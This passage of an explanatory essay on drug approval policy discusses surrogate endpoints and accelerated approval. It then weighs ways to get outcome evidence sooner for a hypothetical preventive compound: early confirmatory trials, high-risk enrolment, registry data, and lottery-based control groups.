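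Abolishing accelerated approval might not lead to better evidence either. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of adult cancer drugs approved over the past two decades. Most of the approvals were regular ones that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of surrogates. Unlike an accelerated approval, a regular approval doesn't oblige the company to confirm the benefit afterwards. In October 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency would compare past surrogates with clinical outcomes (BioCentury, *CDER Director George Tidmarsh’s biomarker comments, in his own words*, 2025). That could show which surrogates are reliable enough to support either kind of approval.

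### Starting the outcome trial early

In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied 102 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs. The median time to convert to full approval was 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval and 5.6 years if it wasn't. Part of the gap may reflect differences between the drugs, since a company with a promising drug has more reason to start the trial early. Drugs that lengthened survival converted after 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 for the others, so a long delay is a warning sign about the drug.

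One trial can serve both purposes. FDA guidance on cancer drugs describes a randomised trial that supports early approval with a surrogate and then continues until it can measure the clinical benefit. For compound X, the organisers could measure the blood protein after a year and keep counting deaths in the same volunteers. Starting early means losing the money already spent on enrolment if X fails a cheaper test in the meantime.

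### Enrolling people at high risk

The trial of compound X must record 1,190 deaths, however long that takes. If its 18,000 volunteers had a yearly mortality of 4% instead of 1.5%, perhaps because they were older or had heart disease, it would reach that number in under two years instead of five. Alternatively, about 7,000 such people would be enough for a five-year trial.

A two-year trial in high-risk people might not show whether X works for the people in the claim, who are aged 60 to 64 and mostly fairly healthy. X might come too late to help people whose arteries are already badly damaged, or it might help only people with a disease. A good result would justify treating high-risk people and make the original claim more likely, but it wouldn't prove the claim. If X takes six years to have any effect, a two-year trial would miss it in any group.

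Companies may be tempted to use a surrogate to reach a larger market, even when it saves little time. Kemp and Prasad compare two breast cancer drugs. The developers of T-DM1 tested it in patients whose cancer had come back and measured survival. Pertuzumab's developers tested it in newly diagnosed patients, a much larger market, and measured how long the cancer took to grow, a surrogate for survival. Both trials took roughly three and a half years, so the surrogate saved little time.

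### Using routine health records

Researchers can use health records and disease registries to help find eligible volunteers, and they can check national death records, instead of arranging another clinic visit, to see who has died. They could also keep checking the records for years after the trial's budget runs out, which would help them detect late effects.

Replacing the control group with old records is much riskier, because it loses the protection of randomisation. Gonzalez, Swersky and Salem (2026) warn in *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* that the quality of the data may differ too. The practice is common where trials are hard to run. Delemarre, Huys and colleagues (2026) report in *Addressing clinical uncertainties in ATMP reimbursement* that 20 of 27 gene, cell and tissue therapies approved in Europe by April 2025 relied on trials without a comparison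 group.

The liver drug Ocaliva shows the danger of committing to a treatment before its long-term benefit is confirmed. It won accelerated approval in 2016, but its confirmatory trials did not show that it reduced deaths or liver transplants. A comparison with records of untreated patients did show a benefit, and the FDA left the drug on the market while it considered more data. In 2025 the FDA identified further safety concerns, and the company withdrew Ocaliva at the agency's request.

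### Keeping a control group while access widens

Once people can get X outside the trial, some of the placebo group will take it. If 30% of the placebo group did so from the start, the measured cut in deaths would shrink from 15% to about 11%, and the trial would need to record about 2,300 deaths instead of 1,190 to detect it. Tidmarsh has asked companies to avoid trials that let control patients switch to the new drug. Refusing a switch is hard to defend to a patient who is getting worse, but easier to defend when the drug is preventive and its benefit is still unknown.

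When supply is limited, a lottery is a fairer way to keep a comparison group. Suppose a health service has enough X in the first year for only 100,000 of the million people who qualify, and it chooses them by lottery. If the claim is true and X works from the start, about 1,270 of those chosen would die that year, compared with 1,490 among 100,000 people still waiting. The difference is about four times its standard error, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce it. Gonzalez and colleagues discuss a related design, the stepped-wedge trial, in which whole clinics or regions start a treatment at different times in random order.

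Both designs need most people on the waiting list to go without X until their turn. They also lose their comparison group once everyone has access, so they work best for effects that appear quickly. If X began to save lives only in the sixth year, the health service would have to keep some people waiting longer than that.
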